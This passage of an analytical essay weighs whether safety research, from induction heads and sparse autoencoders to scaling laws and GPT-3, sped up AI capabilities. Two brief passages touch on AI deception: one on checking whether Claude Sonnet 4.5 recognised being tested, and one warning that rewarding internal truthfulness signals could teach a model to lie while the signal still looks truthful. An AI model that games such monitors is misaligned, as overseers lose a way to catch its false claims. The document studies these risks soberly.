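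Muon was also easy to add to existing software. Jordan and colleagues told users that if they were replacing an already tuned AdamW, they should only need to tune the learning rate, and Moonshot then removed the need for that too. muP, by contrast, requires changes in several parts of a training program, and a mistake in one of them can spoil the benefit without being noticed.

The work at large scale cost far more than the invention and needed a company with a large cluster. Moonshot could afford the runs that revealed the weight growth and the runaway attention scores, which hadn't shown up in the contest. Luck helped too. According to *Dion3* (2026), older versions of two common software packages happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, and newer versions have dropped it. Moonshot's models also consisted mostly of small matrices, which reduced the computation Muon needed, so a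 lab with a different design would have had a harder time.

Industry paid for most of the work on Muon, so a defender of the small-share argument could give industry most of the credit. But splitting the credit by spending would understate the inventors' effect, because both contributions were necessary. Moonshot built on a published method, and if that method had stayed private, Moonshot's engineers would have had to scale up some other candidate, probably a worse one.

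These conditions also help predict which findings about training will spread quickly. A finding that comes with code, lowers the cost of a standard test and replaces one component could spread in months. A paper that explains when a certain ability appears during training offers no replacement component and no obvious standard test to improve on, so somebody would first have to turn it into a method.

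### The papers that vanished

Muon is famous because it worked, unlike many other attempts to replace Adam. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician who is joining the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute, told the foundation that ten years of such attempts have left a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Jordan makes the same complaint and blames researchers who compare their method with a poorly tuned AdamW.

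Muon's central idea was also neglected at first. David Carlson and colleagues published optimisers in 2015 and 2016 that evened out the strength of an update across its directions, and Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a similar idea in 2022. Tuddenham's version applied the steps in a different order from Muon and performed worse than a well-tuned older method. For almost a decade, anyone could have copied the idea, but almost nobody did. This counts against the claim that a published idea reaches every lab at once. It also counts against the fourth premise of the small-share argument, that others would soon have found the same thing, because it took so many years for somebody to make the idea work.

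Suppose that one optimiser paper in 200 spreads as Muon did and speeds up AI by 100 days, while the other 199 have no effect. The average speedup is then half a day per paper, so judging the risk of publishing from Muon alone would overstate the average by a factor of 200. The 200 is made up, but the true number is certainly large.

The average is a poor guide for a researcher with a finished result, however. A method that has just broken a record many skilled people had tried to break has a far higher chance of spreading than one in 200, while an explanation that suggests no change to training has a lower chance. So researchers usually have some idea which kind of paper they have before they publish it, even if they can't predict its eventual use.

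The public record can also miss influential papers. If a closed lab used a finding from an obscure paper in a secret training run, nobody outside the lab would count that paper among the successes.

### How fast do methods move, and how long do secrets last?

Moonshot used Muon in a model with 16 billion weights about four months after the October 2024 record, and in the trillion-weight Kimi K2 after nine months. DeepSeek released a large model trained with it after about a year and a half. Architectures can spread faster. Liu and colleagues based their February 2025 model on the design of DeepSeek-V3, whose report had come out two months earlier, and Kimi K2 followed a similar design. Methods that a large lab has already tested at full size seem to spread faster than those from small groups, because nobody has to repeat the scaling work.

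Mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute worked out better polynomials for Muon, called Polar Express, and the record-holding contest code now includes them. Noah Amsel, one of the developers, says that Microsoft Research and some frontier-scale models also use Polar Express.

There is less evidence on how long training methods stay secret. The best-known case is reasoning models. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and DeepSeek published a working recipe four months later, in January 2025. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before the release, so the secret lasted longer than four months. But once a product shows that something is possible, rivals know what to look for. They get no such hint about a more efficient optimiser, because customers can't see how much a model cost to train, so that kind of secret could last for years.

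Findings can also spread when researchers change jobs. Keller Jordan, the main inventor of the Muon optimizer, now works at OpenAI, so the company can draw on his knowledge as well as the published method.

Labs have published less since about 2022, which makes outside findings more valuable, mainly to the labs that are behind. Suppose a finding would save 35 days for a lab that doesn't have it. If the leading lab has an 80 percent chance of having found it privately, publication speeds up that lab by 7 days on average. A lab further behind, with a 30 percent chance, gains about 25 days. If labs stop publishing altogether, the lab behind can no longer learn from the others' papers, and its chance might drop to 10 percent. Its gain from the finding then rises to about 32 days, while the leader's stays at 7 if it relies mostly on its own research. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern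 doesn't depend on their exact values. Whether the most capable systems arrive sooner as a result depends on how the leader reacts when its rivals get closer.

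## Have safety groups' findings about training improved later models?

Muon and muP came from people who wanted cheaper training. The safety research most often cited as having improved later models began at Anthropic in March 2022, a year before the company released its first product.

### Induction heads

Transformers predict a text better the more of it they have already processed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls this in-context learning, a broader use of the term than learning a task from examples. The paper traces much of it to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Another head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. If B came after A earlier in the text and A now appears again, the induction head finds the B marked with A and makes the model more likely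 to predict B.

The team illustrated the effect with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. A model with induction heads became much better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", because the phrase had appeared earlier. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" both times it appeared earlier.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this advantage jumped after the model had trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed about the same. Before the jump, a model typically gave the right token at most 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, and afterwards it gave about 1.5 times as much. Induction heads formed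 in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the training error. In large models, this happened 1–2 percent of the way through training.

The evidence that induction heads cause the jump is strong for small models. When the team removed these heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads, made the jump only after the team changed the design so that a single head could also see the preceding token. For large models, the team had only correlations, from as few as 15 snapshots of a training run, and it called the overall case preliminary and indirect.

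The stated reason for the work was safety. If abilities can appear abruptly, dangerous ones can too, and a model that learns from its prompt is harder to predict after a long conversation. The paper recommended no changes to model training.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the training texts. If that holds in full-size models, a lab could get induction heads sooner by starting with short texts. But this would save at most the 1–2 percent of the run before the heads appear, equivalent to three to seven days of algorithmic progress at 3x a year.

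### H3

The finding's influence on capabilities came by another route. In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by reading the text in order and keeping a memory of fixed size:

x_t = A × x_{t−1} + B × u_t

y_t = C × x_t + D × u_t

Here u is the current token, x is the memory, y is the output, and A, B, C and D are weights. In 2022 these models did well on audio but lagged far behind transformers on text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using two toy tests that they connected to Anthropic's account of in-context learning.

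In the induction head test, a model reads 30 symbols and must recall the one that followed a special marker. In the associative recall test, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and must give the number paired with a letter, so "a" should produce 2. The group ran both tests on tiny two-layer models and then trained models with about 125 million weights on real text. They scored the larger models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

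| Type of layer | Induction head test | Associative recall test | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | | |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space layers lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed H3 to supply both. As in attention, the layer turns each token into a query Q, a key K and a value V, and then calculates

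output = Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

where SSM stands for state space model. Take the pair "a 3". SSM_shift delays the key by one step, so the information that the last token was "a" arrives together with the 3. Multiplying the two lets the 3 through only if an "a" came just before it. SSM_diag then stores the 3 for the rest of the text, and the multiplication by Q releases it when "a" appears again.

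H3 passed both tests and nearly matched attention on web text. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), it was the first state space design to close most of the gap with attention. A hybrid with 2.7 billion weights that used H3 in all but two layers reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, against 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. That transformer came from another group, so differences in training may explain some of the difference in perplexity. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

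A pure H3 model with 125 million weights passed the toy tests but did worse than a similar transformer on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. It averaged 40.4 percent, against 50.8 percent for the transformer. The hybrid averaged 53.9 percent, so its two attention layers contributed something that neither toy test measured.

### Hyena, Mamba and the hybrids

Several of the same researchers went on to develop Hyena, described in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). Hyena alternates long filters over the text with multiplications for any number of rounds, and H3 is the special case with two. The researchers again chose test tasks from interpretability research and made them harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary. At 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation and no attention layers. If frontier labs had got the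 same saving on their largest models, it would have equaled about 74 days of progress at 3x a year. But Hyena's best-known use is in biology, where a descendant of it is part of Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion weights.

Mamba was more influential. In H3, the weights that control the memory are the same for every token, so the layer can't store a name and skip a filler word. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) has the network calculate B, C and the speed at which the memory updates from the current token. The paper based this change on intuition from two toy tasks, including the induction head test, and took part of its overall design from H3. A Mamba model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba models generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

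Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) brought the H3 and Hyena papers to the attention of safety researchers. She thought the two papers probably wouldn't shorten the time to powerful AI by much, and that their type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Even so, the example made her take the downsides of publishing interpretability research more seriously.

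Her forecast was right about H3 and Hyena, and about models with no attention. It looks wrong about the broader type, because layers with a fixed-size memory now make up most of some leading open models. NVIDIA built its Nemotron 3 family mainly from Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The largest member has 550 billion weights, and in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) NVIDIA claims it runs at five times the speed of other leading open models with similar accuracy.

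Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses full attention in only about one layer in four, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The other layers use Kimi Delta Attention, in which each head keeps one 128 × 128 matrix as its memory, however long the text is. In simplified form, a head with memory S updates it for a key k and a value v by

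S ← S + (v − S k) kᵀ

The head looks up what it has stored for k and replaces it with v. This is associative recall, which one of Fu and colleagues' tests measured.

In *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's researchers describe Kimi Delta Attention as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, which its inventors presented as an improvement on Mamba-2. They also claim that their hybrid was the first of its kind to outperform full attention in fair comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen team has also written faster software for Gated DeltaNet, described in *FlashQLA* (2026).

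Whether these hybrids are the state of the art depends on the comparison. K3 beat every closed model on a blind coding leaderboard hours after its launch, according to the newsletter *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, but that is only one leaderboard in one week. Nobody outside the closed labs knows whether their best models use such layers. Among open models, Wache's "unlikely" has turned out to be a poor prediction.

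### Would it have happened anyway?

Fu and colleagues drew on the induction-head paper. They named a test after induction heads, cited the paper for the claim that such tests capture most of in-context learning, and based a proof sketch on its account of the two attention heads involved. But many of the other ideas they used were older.

The H3 paper credits associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. H3's queries, keys and multiplications are loosely based on linear attention, which dates from 2020. Researchers had already tried gating in state space models for language, as the Gated State Spaces row in the table shows. The second half of the paper describes a way to run state space models faster on AI chips, which follows an approach from FlashAttention and doesn't depend on any theory of in-context learning.

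The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the redesign helped. Adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, which was barely better than guessing on the induction head test, lowered its perplexity to 19.8. The H3 hybrid reached 19.6 and the transformer 20.6, so the hybrid with the older layer had four fifths of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer. If error falls with compute as slowly as it did for AdamW in Liu and colleagues' tests, the remaining 0.2 is equivalent to about 6 percent of training compute, or three weeks of growth at 3x a year. A difference this small could also be due to chance, since the comparison seems to rest on single training runs.

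Mamba's main idea, selection, was also older than the induction-head paper. Gu and Dao call it "quite natural" and note that people had tried special cases of it by 2020. The obstacle was speed, because the shortcut that made state space models fast to train doesn't work when the memory's rules change with every token. They solved this with an algorithm suited to the chips, and interpretability research did not contribute to it. The delta rule that K3 uses appeared in work on linear attention in 2021, also before the induction-head paper.

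The paper probably did add a better reason to trust a small, quick test. On associative recall, S4D scored 14 points below attention, which a researcher might have put down to poor tuning. On the induction head test it was 64 points below. Anthropic's evidence also suggested that failing such a test would matter in real language models. The test was quick to run on a tiny model with 5,000 training examples, and its scores roughly predicted how the pure models ranked on web text. Such a test can spare a lab some large runs. It has also lasted, and *Geometric SSM* (2025) uses it and a harder version of it to compare a new state space design with Mamba.

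A reasonable guess is that the induction-head paper brought H3 forward by only some months, because the Stanford group already knew about the gap on language and was trying to close it. More than four years passed between the induction-head paper and Kimi K3, compared with nine months between Muon's speed record and Kimi K2. During that time, other people solved the problems of speed, scale and stability, any of which could have delayed the hybrids instead. So the paper probably sped up the most capable models by days at most, and possibly not at all.

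A commenter on Wache's post, apparently the interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan, argued that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. He wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He also cautioned that each failure is weak evidence because so few advances last, and that a single success could have a very large effect. People who cite him tend to leave this out. Mamba came out that December, and the hybrids that followed support his caution more than they weaken his conclusion about H3.

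Another commenter was more worried. By his count, far more papers used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and the capabilities papers all seemed to build on Anthropic's work on transformers. He blamed that work's exploratory approach, which tried to understand everything about how transformers learn, and recommended studying only what models value. A third participant replied that targeted work can't reveal problems nobody has thought of. Both points apply to training science, which is mostly exploratory.

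### The challenge to name one example

Earlier in 2023, commenters argued about this more pointedly under *Request*, a forum post in which Nate Soares asked people to stop advancing capabilities. One argued that safety and capabilities research can't be separated, because good interpretability tools are also debugging tools. Another, apparently Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research (roughly, interpretability) had decisively influenced. He thought the record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities".

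One response to the challenge to name a model decisively influenced by research into the inner workings of networks was Hyena, provided it delivered what its inventors promised. It mostly didn't, at least for language. Mamba and the hybrid models are better examples today because they are substantial and close to the state of the art, but calling the induction-head paper's influence on them decisive is too strong. The challenge also excluded scaling laws and RLHF because neither came from looking inside networks.

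Hendrycks also proposed measuring how a method changes a model's general abilities and how it changes a safety score, then checking that only the safety score improves. This works for methods people apply to a model, such as a filter for dangerous requests. It would not have detected the influence of the induction-head paper, which came from readers who built something else. The paper itself changed no model, so it would have scored zero on both measures. The test would also miss the influence of most training science, because most of it consists of explanations.

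### Grokking

A network sometimes memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets the new ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In one run, the network got almost every training example right within about 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on examples it hadn't seen.

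In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the internals of a similar network to find out whether sudden changes can be predicted. The network had learned to add by turning numbers into rotations around a circle. The mechanism for this developed steadily while the test score stayed flat, and the score jumped when training removed the memorised answers. This is encouraging for safety researchers, because they could detect the coming change by measuring the network's internals but not from its test scores.

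For capabilities, the traceable uses are minor. Poli and colleagues cite Power's team as one of the sources for their test tasks, and Wache quotes them thanking both teams. The largest measured gain comes from Grokfast, a 2024 method from a group in Seoul that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient. On small problems, it brings on the jump in up to 50 times fewer steps. There is no public evidence that a lab has used it to train a large language model, and there is good reason to doubt that it would help, because pretraining shows a model most of its text only once or a few times. The long stretch after memorisation that Grokfast shortens therefore mostly doesn't exist.

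In this case, a frontier lab made the discovery and safety researchers built on it, which is also the reverse of what critics fear.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network packs more concepts into its units than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo it by rewriting the first network's internal signal h as a sum of a few recognisable features:

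h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction for one feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training penalises the reconstruction error, and it also penalises the sum of the strengths so that only a few of perhaps millions of features are active at once.

In Wache's thread, the worried commenter expected a solution to superposition to do more harm than good, apart from some short-term benefits for alignment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since trained large sparse autoencoders on their models, but have mainly used them for inspection. In 2025, for example, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to examine whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

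The measured effects of sparse autoencoders on performance are unimpressive. When OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's internal signal with an autoencoder's reconstruction in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. That loss is too large for anyone to build the reconstruction into a product. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful requests, and it gave the work a lower priority. There is no public report of a lab using findings from a sparse autoencoder to train a stronger model.

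### Training with interpretability tools

More recent work uses the tools during training, which is a more direct route to capabilities. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a method based on persona vectors, directions in a model's internal signal that correspond to traits such as flattery or making things up. They added the direction for an unwanted trait while training a model on flawed data. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights, and the model behaved better once they removed the direction. The models had 7 and 8 billion weights, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

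Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has gone further and made such signals part of the reward. In early 2026 it reported training a 12-billion-weight version of Google's open model Gemma 3 to correct its own factual errors, with rewards based on the model's internal signals of whether a claim was true. By the company's measurements, the model became 58 percent less likely to make false claims, and its scores on standard tests held steady.

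By Hendrycks's measure, both results are nearly pure gains for safety. But customers also pay for models that make fewer things up, just as they paid for chatbots trained with RLHF. Estimating the capabilities externality would require knowing how much better Goodfire's model is than one given the same budget and ordinary training, and whether the gain holds in a model a hundred times larger. Neither answer is public, and no frontier lab has said that it trains its released models this way.

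The method could also damage the tools it depends on. A model rewarded when an internal signal looks truthful may learn to make false claims while the signal still looks truthful, and safety researchers would then lose a way of catching those claims.

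## Do scaling laws and the founding of new labs count against the argument?

Scaling laws are stronger evidence against the small-share argument than induction heads or RLHF. Around 2019, a group at OpenAI that included safety researchers worked out these laws, which describe how a language model's error falls as the model, its training data and its compute grow. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which was ten times as large as any comparable model at the time, and several people behind both projects later founded Anthropic. So a few people with safety motives did training science that the whole industry went on to use.

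### Loss as a power of scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with as few as 768 weights and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The results fitted a simple formula for each thing that can hold a model back:

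L = (N_c / N)^0.076 when the number of weights, N, is the limit

L = (D_c / D)^0.095 when the number of training tokens, D, is the limit

L = (C_c / C)^0.050 when the compute, C, is the limit

N_c, D_c and C_c are constants that depend on details such as how the text divides into tokens.

The exponents in the scaling laws are small. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The laws were useful because they were regular. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of it breaking down at the largest scales, so a lab could estimate how good a large model would be before paying for it.

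A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The study's largest model needed about 1.2 × 10^21 operations on the standard schedule of about 131 billion tokens (with repeats). GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, or 267 times as many. The compute law predicts that this increase lowers the loss to 267^−0.05, or 0.76, of its earlier value. With the constant from the paper, the loss falls from about 2.33 to 1.76, and perplexity falls from about 10 to 6. GPT-3 was trained on different text, so this is only the rough size of the gain that OpenAI could expect.

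In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited the scaling laws as part of their reason for building GPT-3. They took the laws as evidence that loss improves smoothly with size, reasoned that the ability to pick up a task from a prompt might improve in the same way, and trained GPT-3 to find out. The ability did improve. With a few examples in the prompt and no further training, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2 percent of the questions in a trivia test, beating models that other researchers had trained for that kind of test and that also had to answer from memory.

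According to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, Dario Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for one model, when a few dozen chips counted as large scale. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued for growing more gradually. A formula that predicted the payoff must have helped his case, though he also had support from Sam Altman and from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who already believed in scaling.

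### The correction from DeepMind

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a lab with ten times as much compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only about 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the weights does. The explanation is that a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches the same loss with fewer tokens and fewer steps.

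Two years later, DeepMind found that the advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a lab with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much data. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and used about the same compute to train. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run.

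They traced part of the mistake to the learning rate. Engineers usually lower it towards zero over a run, which reduces the loss at the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models and measured the loss along the way, before the learning rate had fallen, so short training looked worse than it was. With a small compute budget, it therefore seemed best to train a tiny model for a long time, and to use any extra compute mostly to add weights. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

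Hoffmann and colleagues' list of the largest ordinary language models gives a good idea of how far the original advice had spread:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
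| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Within two years, four other companies or partnerships had built models of GPT-3's class, mostly trained on about the same number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this pattern to the 2020 paper and to GPT-3's example. It is unusually clear evidence that one published insight can reach every lab, though in this case the error spread with it. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to weights, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model with about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

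The original paper therefore helped its followers but also led them to waste compute. If the better division halved the compute needed to reach a given loss, the correction was equivalent to about 230 days of algorithmic progress at 3x a year. Equal scaling has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have replicated it, although one found that the best ratio has fewer tokens per weight when the data is good.

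### How far were these safety researchers?

Kaplan and McCandlish led the scaling-law project, Amodei guided it, and Tom Brown helped write the training software. All four, out of ten authors on the paper, were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021. Six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors became founders, the same four plus Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark.

Amodei's motives are the best documented. His teams at OpenAI had worked on RLHF since 2017. He told Hao in 2019 that they wanted a language model strong enough for a real conversation about human values, and GPT-1 was too weak. He and other safety researchers therefore trained larger and larger versions of what became GPT-2. He also gave a safety reason for hurrying with GPT-3, which was that OpenAI would scale as fast as it could but delay the release, and use its lead to make the model safe. OpenAI began selling access in June 2020, weeks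 after the GPT-3 paper came out.

There is much less evidence about the others. The introduction to the scaling-law paper discusses the subject in terms of performance and gives no safety reason for studying it. Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1 and led the GPT work alongside Amodei, wasn't part of the safety effort, and Sutskever officially directed the scaling of the models, so the safety community shouldn't get all the credit for GPT-3. Safety people held several leading positions in a mixed group, and at least one of them pushed harder for scale than most of his colleagues.

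### A deliberate speedup

Christiano addressed this case in the early 2023 argument about capabilities externalities (the comment is apparently his). He allowed that safety people had plausibly sped up AI, almost entirely by getting the field to spend money on larger models sooner than it otherwise would have, above all with GPT-3. But he did not consider this a by-product of safety research, because they expected scaling to be a big advance in capabilities and set out to make it happen. He thought deliberate projects like this were a much more plausible source of acceleration than research with other aims.

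This answer defends the small-share argument for a person who studies how networks learn and has no wish to make them stronger, because one of the argument's premises is that safety groups don't aim at capabilities, and GPT-3's developers did. But accepting the answer means granting that a small number of people changed an industry, so a group's share of the effort can be a very poor guide to its share of the progress. Small headcounts and budgets are then less reassuring, and the argument has to rest mostly on the group's aims.

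It also applies better to GPT-3 than to the scaling laws. Training GPT-3 took a supercomputer, but the laws could be found without one. The study's largest run would take a single H100 chip about five weeks at 40 percent of its peak speed, which costs about $1,600 at $2 an hour. A hundred such runs would cost $160,000, and most of the runs were far smaller. Chips were slower and more expensive in 2019, but a safety group could easily afford the same study today. It could also have a purely scientific reason to run it, such as predicting what the next generation of models will be able to do.

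The scaling laws gave the labs confidence that a very expensive experiment would be worth the money. Such a finding can redirect hundreds of times more money than it cost to produce, whatever the researchers wanted. Most findings about training don't have this effect. A paper on how an induction head forms, for example, gives nobody a reason to buy ten thousand chips. But anyone who relies on Christiano's distinction should ask what a lab would do differently after reading a paper, as well as what the researchers were aiming at.

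The distinction between safety and capabilities aims is also blurry. Amodei intended to increase capabilities, partly so that he could study how to align a stronger model. Safety researchers who believe they can learn the important things only from the most capable systems have the same reason to build them.

### Would somebody else have scaled up?

The size of the acceleration depends on how long other companies would have taken. Brown and colleagues list the largest language models before GPT-3. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in early 2019, and NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft followed within a year with models of 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. If that roughly elevenfold yearly growth had continued, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion weights in early 2021. GPT-3's paper appeared in May 2020, so by this estimate it was eight or nine months ahead of the trend.

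The estimate could easily be too low. GPT-2 started that run of larger models, and Amodei's team had helped to scale it, so the trend isn't independent of the people in question. Trends also stop when nobody wants to pay for the next step. Hao reports that after GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its compute for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't act until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and had to scrape together their own. The large Chinese technology companies took an interest but treated language models as one project among many.

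DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, but a safety researcher had already argued for doing so. Geoffrey Irving, who had led RLHF work at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo in favour of scaling up language models, which was part of the reason for the lab's shift. So even where a rival seems to have reached the same conclusion, it didn't always do so independently.

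The early scaling work also seems to have helped OpenAI raise money, which is another reason to think the effect was larger. Before Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, Bill Gates was the main holdout. Hao describes how a small group of OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that April, which won him over just enough for the deal to go through. Without the early scaling work, OpenAI might not have had the machines to train GPT-3.

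A critic of Anthropic put these points together in a long, openly one-sided forum post in September 2025. The critic called Amodei and his closest colleagues "moderate accelerationists" who had sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for it, and guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, with Amodei's circle removing most of the obstacles. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong and that Hao wasn't a reliable source on Anthropic, but gave no details, so outsiders can't easily check the reply. The objection to Hao was also about Anthropic, whereas most of Hao's evidence on scaling concerns OpenAI.

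Chips keep getting cheaper, so a company that started scaling later could have made larger jumps. This implies that even if GPT-3 brought chatbots forward by a few years, it brought powerful AI forward by less. People at OpenAI called this effect the hardware overhang and used it as a reason to scale early. They argued that if AI advanced slowly while chips accumulated, the eventual jump would be more sudden and harder to manage. Christiano thought in hindsight that the effect was real.

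The critic replied that GPT-3 and its successors had helped improve chips. Demand from AI companies led NVIDIA to invest and produce more, so a world without GPT-3 would have had fewer AI chips available. Another commenter, who defended working at the labs, agreed that the language model boom had advanced AI hardware but still expected an earlier start to mean a slower final stretch. Neither estimated the size of these effects. GPT-3 probably sped up the products that followed it by several months to a couple of years, and the most capable systems by less. Even several months is far more than the few days that Christiano estimated for his own early work.

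### Being right when the field is wrong

In Christiano's 2021 question-and-answer thread, the participant who doubted that he was only a "small part" of the effort gave a general reason to expect cases like GPT-3. The participant argued that if safety researchers are right about important things that most of the field has wrong, a small group of them might contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field. The participant accepted Christiano's overall point, but added that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other machine learning researchers. Two people in a July 2026 discussion attribute this reply to Beth Barnes, who later founded METR.

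The reply is stronger than its modest tone suggests, because it affects which estimate to use. Suppose there is a one in five chance that safety researchers understand the future of AI much better than the field does. Suppose also that each of them adds ten times as much to capabilities as an ordinary capabilities researcher if they do, and a tenth as much if they don't. The average is about twice as much. But the dangers they worry about mostly exist if they are right, and speeding up AI does the most harm in that case, so the relevant figure is closer to ten. With one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers, using that figure raises the earlier estimate from one day gained per year of research to 84 days.

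This reasoning has a gap, because someone can be right that advanced AI is dangerous without knowing anything useful about how to build it. In the same thread, people asked Christiano about several safety research programmes, including mathematical theories of learning, causal diagrams of an agent's incentives, and abstract models of what an agent is. None of these led anybody to GPT-3. Amodei's group got its advantage from a narrower belief, that larger language models would keep improving and might lead to general AI. A minority of safety researchers held this belief, and so did people such as Sutskever who reached it by another route.

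A participant in the 2026 discussion thought that Barnes's comment had aged well. It does look good after ChatGPT and Anthropic's growth, but it partly described events that had already happened. When Barnes wrote it, GPT-3 was almost a year old and its safety-minded developers had left OpenAI.

### Do new labs count?

One participant opened the 2026 discussion by repeating Christiano's argument that safety researchers do a much larger share of the work on safety than of the work on capabilities. Another replied that this might have been plausible before Anthropic started, and was much more plausible before OpenAI started. This second participant argued that the two companies accounted for a huge share of the decade's progress in capabilities, that both were closely tied to safety researchers, and that anyone who leaves out the founding of labs will badly misjudge the effect of all other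 kinds of safety work.

The ties between AI safety and the labs predate Anthropic. DeepMind got its first major investment from Peter Thiel after an introduction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of superhuman AI. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million when it was still a small non-profit. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety.

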